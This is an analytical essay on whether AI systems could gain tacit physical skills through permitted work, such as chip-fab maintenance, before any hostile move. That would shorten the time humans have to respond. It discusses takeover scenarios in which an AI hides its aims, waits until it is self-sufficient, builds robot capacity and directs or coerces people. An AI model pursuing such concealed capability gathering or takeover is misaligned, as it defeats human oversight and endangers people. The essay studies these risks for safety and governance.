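# Whether AI can acquire physical know-how through legitimate deployment before acting

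## Tacit know-how and the claim that it would slow a hostile AI

Tacit knowledge, or know-how, is skill that people can exercise but cannot fully write down. They usually learn it by practice or by working beside someone who has it. The idea comes from philosophy and the sociology of science. It now figures in the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the world's manufacturing, repair and laboratory work depends on such skill, and a system trained on every textbook might still be unable to do that work. Some people conclude that an AI system acting against humans would need months or years of physical practice before it could manage without them, and that people could use that time to stop it. Others reply that AI systems may get the practice earlier, in ordinary jobs that people give them.

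Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the term. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he observed that he could know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". Its first example is that people can pick out a face they know among a million but usually cannot explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, points out that Polanyi's claim is ambiguous. He might have meant that nobody can ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody can put all of it into words at once. The second would be a much smaller obstacle to a machine learning the skill.

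### The laser builders

The best-known case study is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist of science Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through gas at that pressure without setting off an arc. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

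In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. A considerable amount had been published on it by then, but nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

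Some of this was plain secrecy among competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. But the successful builders also did not know everything their success depended on. One of them recognised, only because of previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. A second British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

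Collins accepted that a laboratory might re-invent the device from written instructions. He also admitted that the field he had picked suited his thesis unusually well, because it was so new that nobody had learned its tricks as a student. But the effect also appears in fields from veterinary surgery to nuclear weapons, and the delay can be much longer. Collins (2001) studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that Western physicists repeated only some twenty years after Russian physicists first made it, and attributed at least part of the gap to tacit knowledge. According to an essay on the blog Nintil, one trick was to grease the fine thread in the apparatus by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. A group in Glasgow adopted the method and found that only some people had the right kind of skin.

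### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Looking back on the laser study, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, wrote that he had run three different things together.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unstated because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise the learner lacks it. For example, a cook might hand over a recipe and forget to mention that her oven runs hot. Much of what the laser builders passed on during their visits was relational.

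Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals only "borrow" it, as Collins put it in an article that the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) excerpted. Cycling through traffic takes collective knowledge, because the rider needs a sense of what other road users expect and will tolerate. Most real skills involve all three kinds.

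Collins holds that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that they cannot do so with the third "as far as we can foresee". Balancing on a bicycle illustrates his point. Polanyi had given a formula for it: a rider leaning by an angle α at speed v should steer toward the lean, into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by calculating this, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins is now describing the task rather than anyone's knowledge, since a robot's success changes nothing about how a human cyclist knows what to do. The objection seems right as philosophy, but it matters little to the question of delay, which depends only on whether a machine can do the task by some means.

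Of these, somatic skill is the best candidate for a machine to learn from practice alone, because every attempt has a clear physical result, as when a bicycle stays up or falls. Relational knowledge is a mixed case. Trial and error can uncover a hidden requirement, though being told by a colleague is far quicker, and sometimes copying is enough. Some early laser builders made a crucial electrical lead short enough only because they had copied a working design, and did not know that the length mattered.

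Practice alone will not supply collective knowledge. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but how irregular an acceptable loaf can be depends on the society around the bakery. Collins and Thorne (2026) make a related case about large language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms largely in talk within closed groups of experts, while the models learn from what people have written down. But the obstacle is access, which can change. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as part of this talk, and an AI system working in a laboratory could receive those. Collective knowledge also matters less where success has a physical test, such as whether a laser fires.

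### The delay argument

The claim that missing know-how would hold up a hostile AI has appeared in several forms. Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Sokolsky grants that such a system could out-think all of humanity, and argues that it would still depend on human hands for its research and development "for a very long time". Another online essay, *One does not simply replace the humans*, adds that the system would have to replace the people who look after its computers and the power grid without revealing what it was doing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, makes a similar point with chip factories that have lost their staff. Spelled out, the argument has seven steps:

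1. The plan needs physical skill. A system that wants to harm or displace people has to build, repair or run things, if only the machines that keep it going.
2. Part of that skill is tacit, so the system cannot get it from text.
3. Reasoning and computer simulation cannot fill the gap, so the system must practise on real equipment, through robots or through people it directs.
4. The practice takes months or years, because physical trials run at their own pace.
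5. The practice begins only with the hostile move, meaning the first step the system takes against human interests that people would try to stop if they saw it.
6. People can notice the hostile move or the practice that follows, and recognise the danger.
7. So people have time to respond.

The time in the last step is the response window, which runs from the first sign that people could recognise as dangerous to the point at which they can no longer stop the plan. This window can be shorter than the practice period. If a system practised for two years and gave no recognisable sign until the last month, people would have about a month to respond, so the argument depends on step 6 as much as on step 4.

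Step 3 has drawn the most direct challenge. A commenter on *Contra EY* said the crux was how well an AI could simulate physical systems. It would need no real experiments if its simulations were perfect, but below some high standard of accuracy it would need someone in the physical world to run experiments on human time-scales. The laser study supports the sceptics of simulation, at least for new devices. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked, so a simulation built on any one of them would have been a poor guide. However, a much better physicist might have resolved the contradictions, and an advanced AI might be that capable.

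Step 4 is hard to quantify. The misunderstanding about electrodes delayed one laboratory by perhaps six months, while the sapphire measurement took two decades. Neither group had the urgency that a hostile system might have, or the ability to run a thousand attempts in parallel.

### Where an AI model keeps a skill

Step 5 usually goes unstated. Whether it holds depends partly on how an AI system comes to have a skill in the first place.

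The AI systems discussed here are mostly neural networks, which store what they learn in their weights, a very large set of numbers that govern how the network turns an input into an output. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes training as a process in which the network makes guesses, some form of supervision marks the better ones, and the weights shift to make better guesses more likely. After many repetitions, the network performs well. The same principle applies to a robot, with camera images and sensor readings as inputs and movements as outputs.

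After training, the developer deploys the model. Most deployed models do not change their weights as they work. A robot may use recent camera footage to adjust to the particular cable in its gripper, yet be no better at handling cables in general after a month. Its work does produce logs of video, sensor readings, commands, failures and staff corrections. The developer may use those logs to train the next version, and the skill then appears in a new set of weights. "Learning on the job" therefore usually depends on a company doing further training. The model that gains the skill can be a different system from the one that practised, and sometimes a different firm controls it.

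A system can also keep notes outside its weights, in a text file or a database that it searches when a similar case comes up. Notes work very well for relational knowledge. For example, a one-line note saying "Keep the top lead short" would have saved a laser builder a good deal of trouble. For the reason Polanyi gave, notes are a bad way to store somatic skill.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured a gap of this sort for judgements about texts. They collected 317 million human judgements, from reader votes to prizes, on 2.8 million pieces of writing in fields such as mathematics, law and fiction. They trained one model directly on the texts and judgements, while others used only written criteria and automatic checks that the researchers extracted from the same material. The directly trained model predicted people's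 choices better in every field, and in peer review and creative writing the criteria captured only 61 to 85 per cent of the preference. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, and the study did not test physical skills. But the result makes it likely that a model trained on examples can store things in its weights that a written note would miss.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, which is another way they differ from a craftsman's skill. In the laser study, only people who had built a laser themselves could pass the technique on, and teaching it took up their time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and his own development programme stood still for that year. Each new human apprentice has to start again, but once one model has learned to align a laser, a thousand machines can run the same weights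 the next day, with no loss to the first machine.

The copies will not all work equally well, since a robot with a worn gripper or a different camera is in much the same position as the Glasgow physicist with dry skin. A hostile system would also have to be the model with the skill, obtain its weights, or find a way to direct the machines that run them. Even so, the long training would need to happen only once, and it would not matter much where it happened.

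An AI system could acquire physical know-how in legitimate deployment, which is work that its developers, owners and customers have permitted and want done. Manufacturers and laboratories have their own reasons to want machines with manual skills, and people who watched a machine acquire them would see a product improving. The claim that tacit know-how would slow a hostile AI assumes that the AI starts practicing only when it makes its hostile move, but it might have finished practicing by then.

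## The argument that AI could learn the skills in permitted work

Cotra gave this reply to Lee in 2026, when the magazine *Asterisk* brought them together to discuss how long AI systems would go on needing people. When they turned to chip factories, or fabs, Lee asked her to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from causing one problem.

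Cotra gave two answers. The first was that companies would already have trained AI systems on this tacit knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The second was that AI systems might become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

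Fast learning would answer the delay argument by shortening the practice AI needs. Training in permitted work would answer it by starting that practice earlier, so that even a slow learner could be ready in time. Early training therefore matters most if AI cannot learn quickly, which would be the case if Reed (2026) is right in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can master most fields only through deployment in the real economy.

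Lee doubted that companies had enough to gain from replacing a fab's staff. They would save the salaries, but he was not sure that the fab would run much faster. He supposed that machines already did most of the routine work and that people stayed on to fix them, which takes rare knowledge and a willingness to work nights. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, said that a shortage of people with the right training comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production home. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is preparing to supply. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main bottleneck was expertise that is hard to write down. If so, that expertise will be hard to automate, but a company that got it into a model it could copy would make a great deal of money.

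Chipmakers are now trying to automate some of the upkeep that Lee had in mind. Samsung has set up a team to put robots into its fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reported that the team will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Three large memory-chip makers have formed an alliance to standardize robot charging, which Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, described as part of a push toward unmanned fabs. GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Two of the company's four-legged Spot robots in Singapore have completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99 per cent success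 rate.

The incentive seems real, but AI has yet to learn most of the skills. Spot collects readings, and GlobalFoundries is only starting to work out what a humanoid could usefully do.

### Self-sufficient AI and two forecasts

The exchange about fabs was part of a larger disagreement over what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In her newsletter at the start of 2026, Cotra defined it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to repair and replace its own equipment to keep running. To grow, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power sources to run them. She chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it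 would also be killing themselves.

A capable model alone would not meet Cotra's definition. If people still built and maintained the power plants, AI systems might struggle to keep the grid going after those people died, even if they could have learned the work. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as a strength. She expects AI companies, fabs and the firms that equip them to race to automate themselves as soon as the technology allows, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

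Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and that it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee's doubts come largely from writing about robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he watched sidewalk robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but the robots are still not everywhere. He does not think they needed a major breakthrough, and he blames the delay on some mixture of engineering for reliability, the labour of maintaining them, and thin profits.

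He expects humanoid robots to be much harder. Their hands do not come close to human ones in touch or fine control, and a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not pay for itself. Even after a prototype exists with all the abilities of a human body, Lee would allow ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired machines. He also thinks many jobs will keep a last 1 per cent that only a person can do, such as moving through a crawl space to connect a fibre-optic cable. These tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile would need someone on site.

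Cotra replied that companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that software probably limits these robots more than hardware does. Both said what evidence would change their minds, such as the number and cost of humanoid robots over the next few years.

Know-how is only part of the obstacle. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and point out that someone would still have to manufacture them. Learning the skills early would not remove that delay, but years of legitimate deployment might, because the customers who gave the robots their practice would also have bought many of them.

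The two forecasters were closer on a weaker milestone. Cotra asked about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee thought the number would be more like tens of millions. But he agreed that, if people put up with it, an AI could run a society this way a decade or longer before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. Cotra cares about the number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a few people it had coerced or won over.

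If humans did the physical work, the AI would need only the expertise. Practice would still help, because an AI that had only read the manuals would be coaching them from the same position as the would-be teachers in Collins's study who had never built the laser.

### Five premises

Cotra made the early-learning argument in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Permitted work uses the skills that the hostile plan will need.
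2. The experience ends up in the system that later acts, or in one that it can use.
3. The skill transfers, so that what a system learned in the permitted job still works on the tasks and in the conditions of the plan.
4. The learning does not prompt people to stop it or to take the skill away.
5. The system does not make its hostile move before the learning is finished.

If all five are true, an AI will have learned the physical skills it needs by the time it makes a hostile move. People may still have time to respond, because other parts of its plan, such as building machines, may be slow. But they can no longer count on the months or years the AI would otherwise have spent learning those skills.

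The system does not need any hostile intent while it learns, just as a locksmith who turns to burglary need not have planned it as an apprentice. The companies supply the motive for the learning. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, each of which is good for profits.

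The intent to cause harm could come after the skill, and from another source. Further training might change the system's goals, a thief might copy the weights, or a different AI system might take control of the machines. So a developer who showed that a robot's model was harmless throughout its years in a factory would not have ruled out later harmful use of its skill.

Intent does affect how easily the other conditions hold. A system with no hostile aims has no reason to strike early, but nobody is choosing its jobs according to a plan, so it will learn whatever customers want and may miss something essential. A system that was already scheming could seek out the most useful work, but it might reveal its aims by doing so.

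### Whether the right system would have the right skills

Permitted work overlaps most with a hostile plan when the plan is for AI to carry on without people. A turbine, for example, needs the same repairs whoever uses the electricity. Even then, customers may not pay for everything the plan needs. Collier pointed out that a fab depends on a long chain of suppliers, and that companies have less reason to automate the obscure parts of that chain than the fab itself. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robotics, which she compared to the way language models learned coding, conversation, essay writing and history at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. Her answer relies heavily on transfer, since the robots would have to do jobs nobody had specifically trained them to do.

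An AI might also choose methods that no business would use. A commenter on Alexey Turchin's LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggested that robots forced to make chips on their own could draw the circuits with electron beams instead of the extreme ultraviolet light used in the most advanced fabs. That would be far slower and tie up much more capital, but the underlying technology is probably simpler. Cotra mentioned a stranger possibility, in which very advanced AI systems direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Years of work in an ordinary fab would do little to prepare an AI for that research.

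The delay argument still applies to any skill that permitted work leaves out. Even one missing skill can matter a great deal, since robots that could run every machine in a chip fab except one would not produce any chips.

Which AI ends up with the experience depends partly on business arrangements. Suppose a chipmaker trains a maintenance model on its own records and keeps the weights on its own computers. A hostile language model at another company gains nothing from this directly. It would have to steal the weights, take over the robots or trick somebody into running them on its behalf, and people could notice any of these hostile moves. But if a single developer collects records from hundreds of customers and uses them to train one general model that also writes software and plans projects, that model has both the skill and the ability to plan. Lee allowed for a case in between when he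 said there might be "some AI out there" with all the information that the others needed.

If the hostile system cannot access the experience, it lacks the know-how even though that know-how exists elsewhere. It then starts practicing late, as the delay argument assumes.

Lee's thought experiment also shows why transfer could be difficult. The people who vanish include the suppliers who send spare parts and the specialists who answer the telephone, as well as the fab's own staff. A robot trained in a working fab would have learned maintenance with those people available. Cotra accepts that unexpected things will come up, but her forecast assumes that AI systems will be able to handle unfamiliar tasks within ten years. If their skills transfer only partly, early practice will shorten the delay but not eliminate it, and the dispute will be about how much delay remains.

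### Whether people would see a threat

Turchin thought that if an AI built ordinary robots to replace humans, its work would be "visible and attacked before completion". This is one reason stories about AI killing everyone tend to involve nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that could multiply before anyone noticed. He then looked for a scenario without nanotechnology, and described an AI that secretly takes power in one country, builds a robot workforce there in perhaps a year, and only then attacks the rest of the world. Chip fabs are the hardest part. The country is most exposed to outside strikes during this buildup, so he expected the AI to put much of the work underground.

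One commenter replied that AI would not need secrecy. If AI could develop a data centre that robots maintained, companies would happily buy and sell it, and would help with the parts that the AI could not yet do. The robot part of the economy would outgrow the human part and could outbid people for security services, media influence and lobbying. When AI eventually wanted people's land, the change might look "less like a war and more like a powerful landlord pushing them out". Another participant argued that people who cannot win a political majority for restricting AI today should not expect to win one once the economy depends on it. Others thought that large nuclear powers would still resist if they saw an AI taking over a country or region.

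Turchin and the commenter disagree partly because they assume a different order of events. Turchin's robots appear after an AI has seized a government, so anyone who discovers them has good reason to be alarmed. In the commenter's reply, the robots appear before any takeover and already have customers. People could see both build-ups, but the second would look like ordinary business. GlobalFoundries and Boston Dynamics announced their fab plans in a press release, which supports the commenter's view.

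People other than the buyers also have a say. Trade unions, voters or a rival government might restrict robots over concerns about jobs, accidents or military strength, which would stop the learning even if they had never considered an AI takeover. The type of restriction matters too. A ban on new deployments would prevent further practice, but whoever held the existing weights could still copy them. Rules that kept one company's robot records out of another company's general model would do more to keep planning and physical skill apart.

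### Whether the system would wait

An AI that needs to survive in order to pursue its goals has a reason to be patient. As AI Impacts pointed out, killing all humans before it could do everything its supply chain requires would be risky. A comment on *One does not simply replace the humans* described how such a system might cooperate for as long as that was useful, while checking at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop holding back.

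The post itself gives the main argument against waiting. Getting people to build an entire industrial base takes a long time, and meanwhile other developers will create other AI systems, some of which may defend humans. The first system may also expect its own developer to discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. It might then prefer a poor chance now to a better one it expects never to get. If it does act early, people regain whatever delay its missing skills cause. In Turchin's scenario, for example, the AI takes over a country before it has the robots, which leaves its opponents about a year.

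*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional history of the next several years with two endings, is the best-known scenario in which an AI waits before acting. In the ending where AI companies keep racing, the United States and China open special economic zones in 2028 for new factories and laboratories. High salaries attract human workers, and the AI instructs them in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, more zones open around the world.

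The AI could probably win a fight well before it starts one, but it waits because more power makes success more certain. People grow more trusting with each peaceful week. The attack comes in mid-2030, about two years after the first zones appear.

The early-learning argument needs this order, with a permitted robot economy first and the attack later. However, the story does not depend much on tacit knowledge. In it, people last have a plausible chance of staying in control in December 2027, before any zones exist. By mid-2028 its AI is also far beyond the best humans in every field, and such an AI might learn physical skills quickly no matter when it began.

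Kokotajlo seems to expect as much. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described superintelligent systems converting car factories to robot production and creating a robot economy within months. They would control today's best robots directly, or perhaps start by coaching unskilled workers. If he is right, the delay would be short even for an AI that had never worked in a factory, and the argument that AI could learn the skills beforehand would hardly be needed.

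### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. Writing one also makes people specify details that a general argument can leave vague, such as who builds the robots and what the AI does in the meantime. Kokotajlo and colleagues got feedback from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out events. They say this made their thinking much more concrete than the usual discussions do.

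None of this makes the sequence likely, because a story can be plausible at every step and still be improbable as a whole. The *AI 2027* team called their task impossible, warned that their uncertainty rises substantially after 2026, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year in their forecasts for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which publishes the team's forecasts, moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over all of a company's software engineering from late 2029 to mid 2028. The story has a similar milestone in March 2027.

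The robot numbers are even weaker evidence. To estimate how fast a robot economy could grow, the team drew on the conversion of car factories in the Second World War, the fact that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars within a year, and the speed at which plants and insects multiply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a similar comparison with fruit flies and judges it weak evidence on its own. Fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but nobody knows whether robots could.

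Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, complains that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical tools they have, and then estimate how long they would take to build it. The same method would suit Lee's empty fab. Researchers would have to specify what the robots had practised before the staff disappeared, which spare parts were in stock and how well the old skills carried over, and then estimate the time to the first working chip.

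## Models of how early experience shortens a later delay

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a computer simulation from November 2026 to argue that restricting what AI systems know and control does more for safety than limiting their intelligence alone. The simulation can also be used to examine early learning, although Luuk did not design it for that. It includes most of what an estimate for Lee's empty fab would need: what the AI knows at the start, how long each physical test takes, and how well the AI chooses what to test.

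### Luuk's simulation

The simulated agent has 100 ideas about the world to test, each of which may improve its abilities. Whether an idea helps depends on which others it has already adopted, and the agent cannot test some ideas until it has confirmed others. In most scenarios, Luuk also adds ideas that never help. The agent tests one idea at a time, and each test takes the same amount of time whether or not the idea works, except where Luuk adds an approval delay.

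Intelligence here means only skill at choosing what to test. With probability β the agent picks the most useful idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect chooser. If a fraction r of the available ideas are useful, the chance that a test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r. The speed-up from intelligence is the ratio of two such chances, with β₁ for the weaker agent and β₂ for the stronger:

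speed-up = [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r] ÷ [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r]

Suppose 5 per cent of the ideas are useful, about the success rate Luuk assumes for scientific research. The superintelligent agent succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5 per cent, of its tests. The regular agent succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent, so the superintelligent one is about 6.2 times as fast. If half the ideas were useful, the speed-up would fall to 1.7, because guessing would work nearly as well. The speed-up cannot exceed β₂ ÷ β₁, which is nine for these two agents, however rare the useful ideas are.

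Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at every level of intelligence. The last three columns give the average time, in arbitrary units, the agent took to make every improvement available to it.

| Scenario | Known at start | Time per test | Approval gates | Regular | Superintelligent | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 1 | none | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
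| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 1 | none | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Digital, weak safeguards | 10% | 1 | none | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, strong safeguards | 10% | 1 | 10, each 20 times slower | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical, weak safeguards | 10% | 100 | none | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, strong safeguards | 10% | 100 | 10, each 5 times slower | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

In the "Connecting the dots" scenario, which has no useless ideas, the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one. "Disaster waiting to happen" adds three useless ideas for every real one, which makes the regular agent take more than four times as long but hardly slows the superintelligent agent. The other scenarios have nine useless ideas for every real one.

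Without approval gates, a perfect chooser needs about 902 units of time in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. That is about nine tests in each, so almost the whole gap comes from Luuk's choice to make physical tests a hundred times slower. The simulation illustrates how slow tests would affect a very intelligent agent, but it is not evidence of how slow real tests are.

### What early learning changes in the model

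Luuk places the simulation within a list of conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, know enough at the start or learn the rest quickly, then quickly gain control of something dangerous and misuse it. Luuk says a system might know too little at the start, for example because essential details may be tacit. In that case, he expects physical testing to stretch the learning over months or years.

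Early learning would move the system from "knowledge insufficient" to "knowledge sufficient" before its hostile move. Luuk measures time from when the system comes into existence, but the delay argument concerns the time after a hostile move. A system could learn slowly in factories for three years, as Luuk expects, and have nothing left to learn by the time it acted. Luuk's conditions do not exclude this, because he presents them as sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe and notes that slower routes exist.

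None of the six scenarios covers the case at issue, an agent that starts with a lot of knowledge in a world where tests are slow. Both scenarios with 70 per cent starting knowledge use fast tests, and both with slow tests start at 10 per cent. In an appendix, Luuk also compares 10 and 70 per cent starting knowledge with the other settings held fixed. Agents that knew less at the start took longer, but he gives no figures and does not specify the test time.

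The main results do not show that restricting starting knowledge slows an agent down, although Luuk treats them as confirmation that it does. In the digital scenario without gates, the superintelligent agent starts with 10 per cent of the knowledge and finishes in 10.5 units, sooner than in either scenario where it starts with 70 per cent. The scenarios that take much longer have slow tests or approval gates, and these alone would explain the difference.

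Running "Connecting the dots" with physical tests would not settle the matter either. With no gates, every time in that row would be a hundred times longer, so the perfect chooser would need 1,140 units, more than the 902 it needs when it starts with far less knowledge. This is probably because each run continues until the agent has no real ideas left that it can test, and an agent that knows more can usually test more. In all six scenarios the agents confirmed about nine to twelve ideas, whatever they knew at the start.

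A hostile plan requires only certain skills, so the learning it needs has a fixed end point. Suppose the plan needs ten results, which must be established one after another, and each takes 100 units of time. An AI starting from nothing needs 1,000 units, even if it chooses every step perfectly. If permitted work has already supplied nine of the results, it needs only 100 more units, and if permitted work has supplied all ten, it needs none. Learning those results took just as long, but the AI did it before making its hostile move.

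This version favors the early-learning argument because it treats knowledge as a list of facts that are equally useful in every setting. Luuk also assumes that once an agent has learned enough, it continues to know enough, but skill with a particular machine can lose its value when somebody replaces the machine.

Luuk's account also covers more than knowledge. In the digital domain, adding gates made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent agent had wasted so little time to begin with. If an AI has already learned what it needs, Luuk advises concentrating on control, for example by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. But a robot with a job in a power station already has permission to be there and to touch the equipment, so the approvals would have to cover individual actions. Luuk acknowledges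 that companies have a commercial incentive to remove approvals that slow work down.

### An illustration with one slow step

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes 100,000 hours of practice to learn, and an AI can spread the practice evenly over 100 machines that share what they learn. Each machine then needs 1,000 hours, or about 42 days of continuous practice. If legitimate work has already covered 95 per cent of the practice, 5,000 hours remain, which is 50 hours per machine, or about two days.

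Now add a step that takes 60 days, cannot be split between machines, and has never come up in the permitted work. It might be running a new kind of furnace for long enough to see whether the lining survives. If the step has to follow the practice, the whole delay is

delay = (1 − s) × H ÷ M + F

where s is the share of practice already done, H the total hours of practice, M the number of machines and F the length of the slow step. Without early learning the delay is about 102 days, and with it about 62. The AI has done 95 per cent of the practice in advance, but the delay has fallen by only about 40 per cent.

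If the AI can practise while the furnace runs, early learning saves no time, because the delay is 60 days with or without it. Buying more machines would not shorten the delay either. With 1,000 machines, the remaining practice would take five hours, but people would still have the full 60 days.

Whether earlier experience can remove the 60-day delay also depends on what causes it. If the AI spends that time finding out whether the furnace lining survives, a single earlier test during legitimate deployment in an ordinary factory would have made later tests unnecessary. If it is waiting for concrete to harden, it must wait again for every new building, however experienced it is, unless it can use one that is already standing.

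The 95 per cent is probably the most optimistic number here. In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) modelled a producer who gets better at a technology by using it. The producer loses some of that expertise when switching to another technology, and loses more the bigger the technological leap. Repairing ordinary turbines after a takeover would be a small leap for a robot that had repaired them before, but making chips with electron beams would be a large one for a robot trained in a conventional fab.

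Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured losses of this kind on an aircraft production line. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour used on each. The 112th plane needed about a sixth as much labour as the first, but later planes needed more than the 112th. Part of the increase came from a new version with a shorter fuselage, which shared only about 70 per cent of its production tasks with the older versions built alongside it in the same plants. Lockheed was also losing experience, partly through layoffs and staff turnover, and only 61 per cent of what it had at the start of a year remained at the end.

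An AI company need not lose experience when staff leave, because it can store the weights. The bigger problem for the early-learning argument is incomplete overlap between the early practice and the later task. If early practice covered 70 per cent of what was needed instead of 95, 30,000 hours would remain in the illustration, or twelve and a half days on the 100 machines. Benkard regarded 70 per cent as an upper limit for the overlap between entirely different aircraft. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found even weaker carry-over in semiconductors, where experience with one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of seven generations, and the statistical significance was marginal even in those two.

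Experience that only partly carries over can still save a lot of labour. By Benkard's estimates, doubling a firm's experience cuts the labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. If only 70 per cent of the old experience counts, the first plane of a new version takes about 25 to 30 per cent more labour than it would with full carry-over, but far less than it would with no experience. All these figures come from human workforces, and robots may carry skills over better or worse than people do.

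### Reed's good news

The illustration assumes that the AI has to practise. Reed gives the fullest argument for this. He thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that AI companies have no records that would let them practise most jobs. The internet is full of software, so a model can learn programming from examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from those to learning chess from commentary instead of games. He argues that a more efficient learner would not help where the relevant data does not exist.

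Reed does not expect simulation to fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a job if it cannot check its work against the world. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. Some information also does not exist until customers react to a real product. He concludes that AI will master most fields only through slow and expensive deployment.

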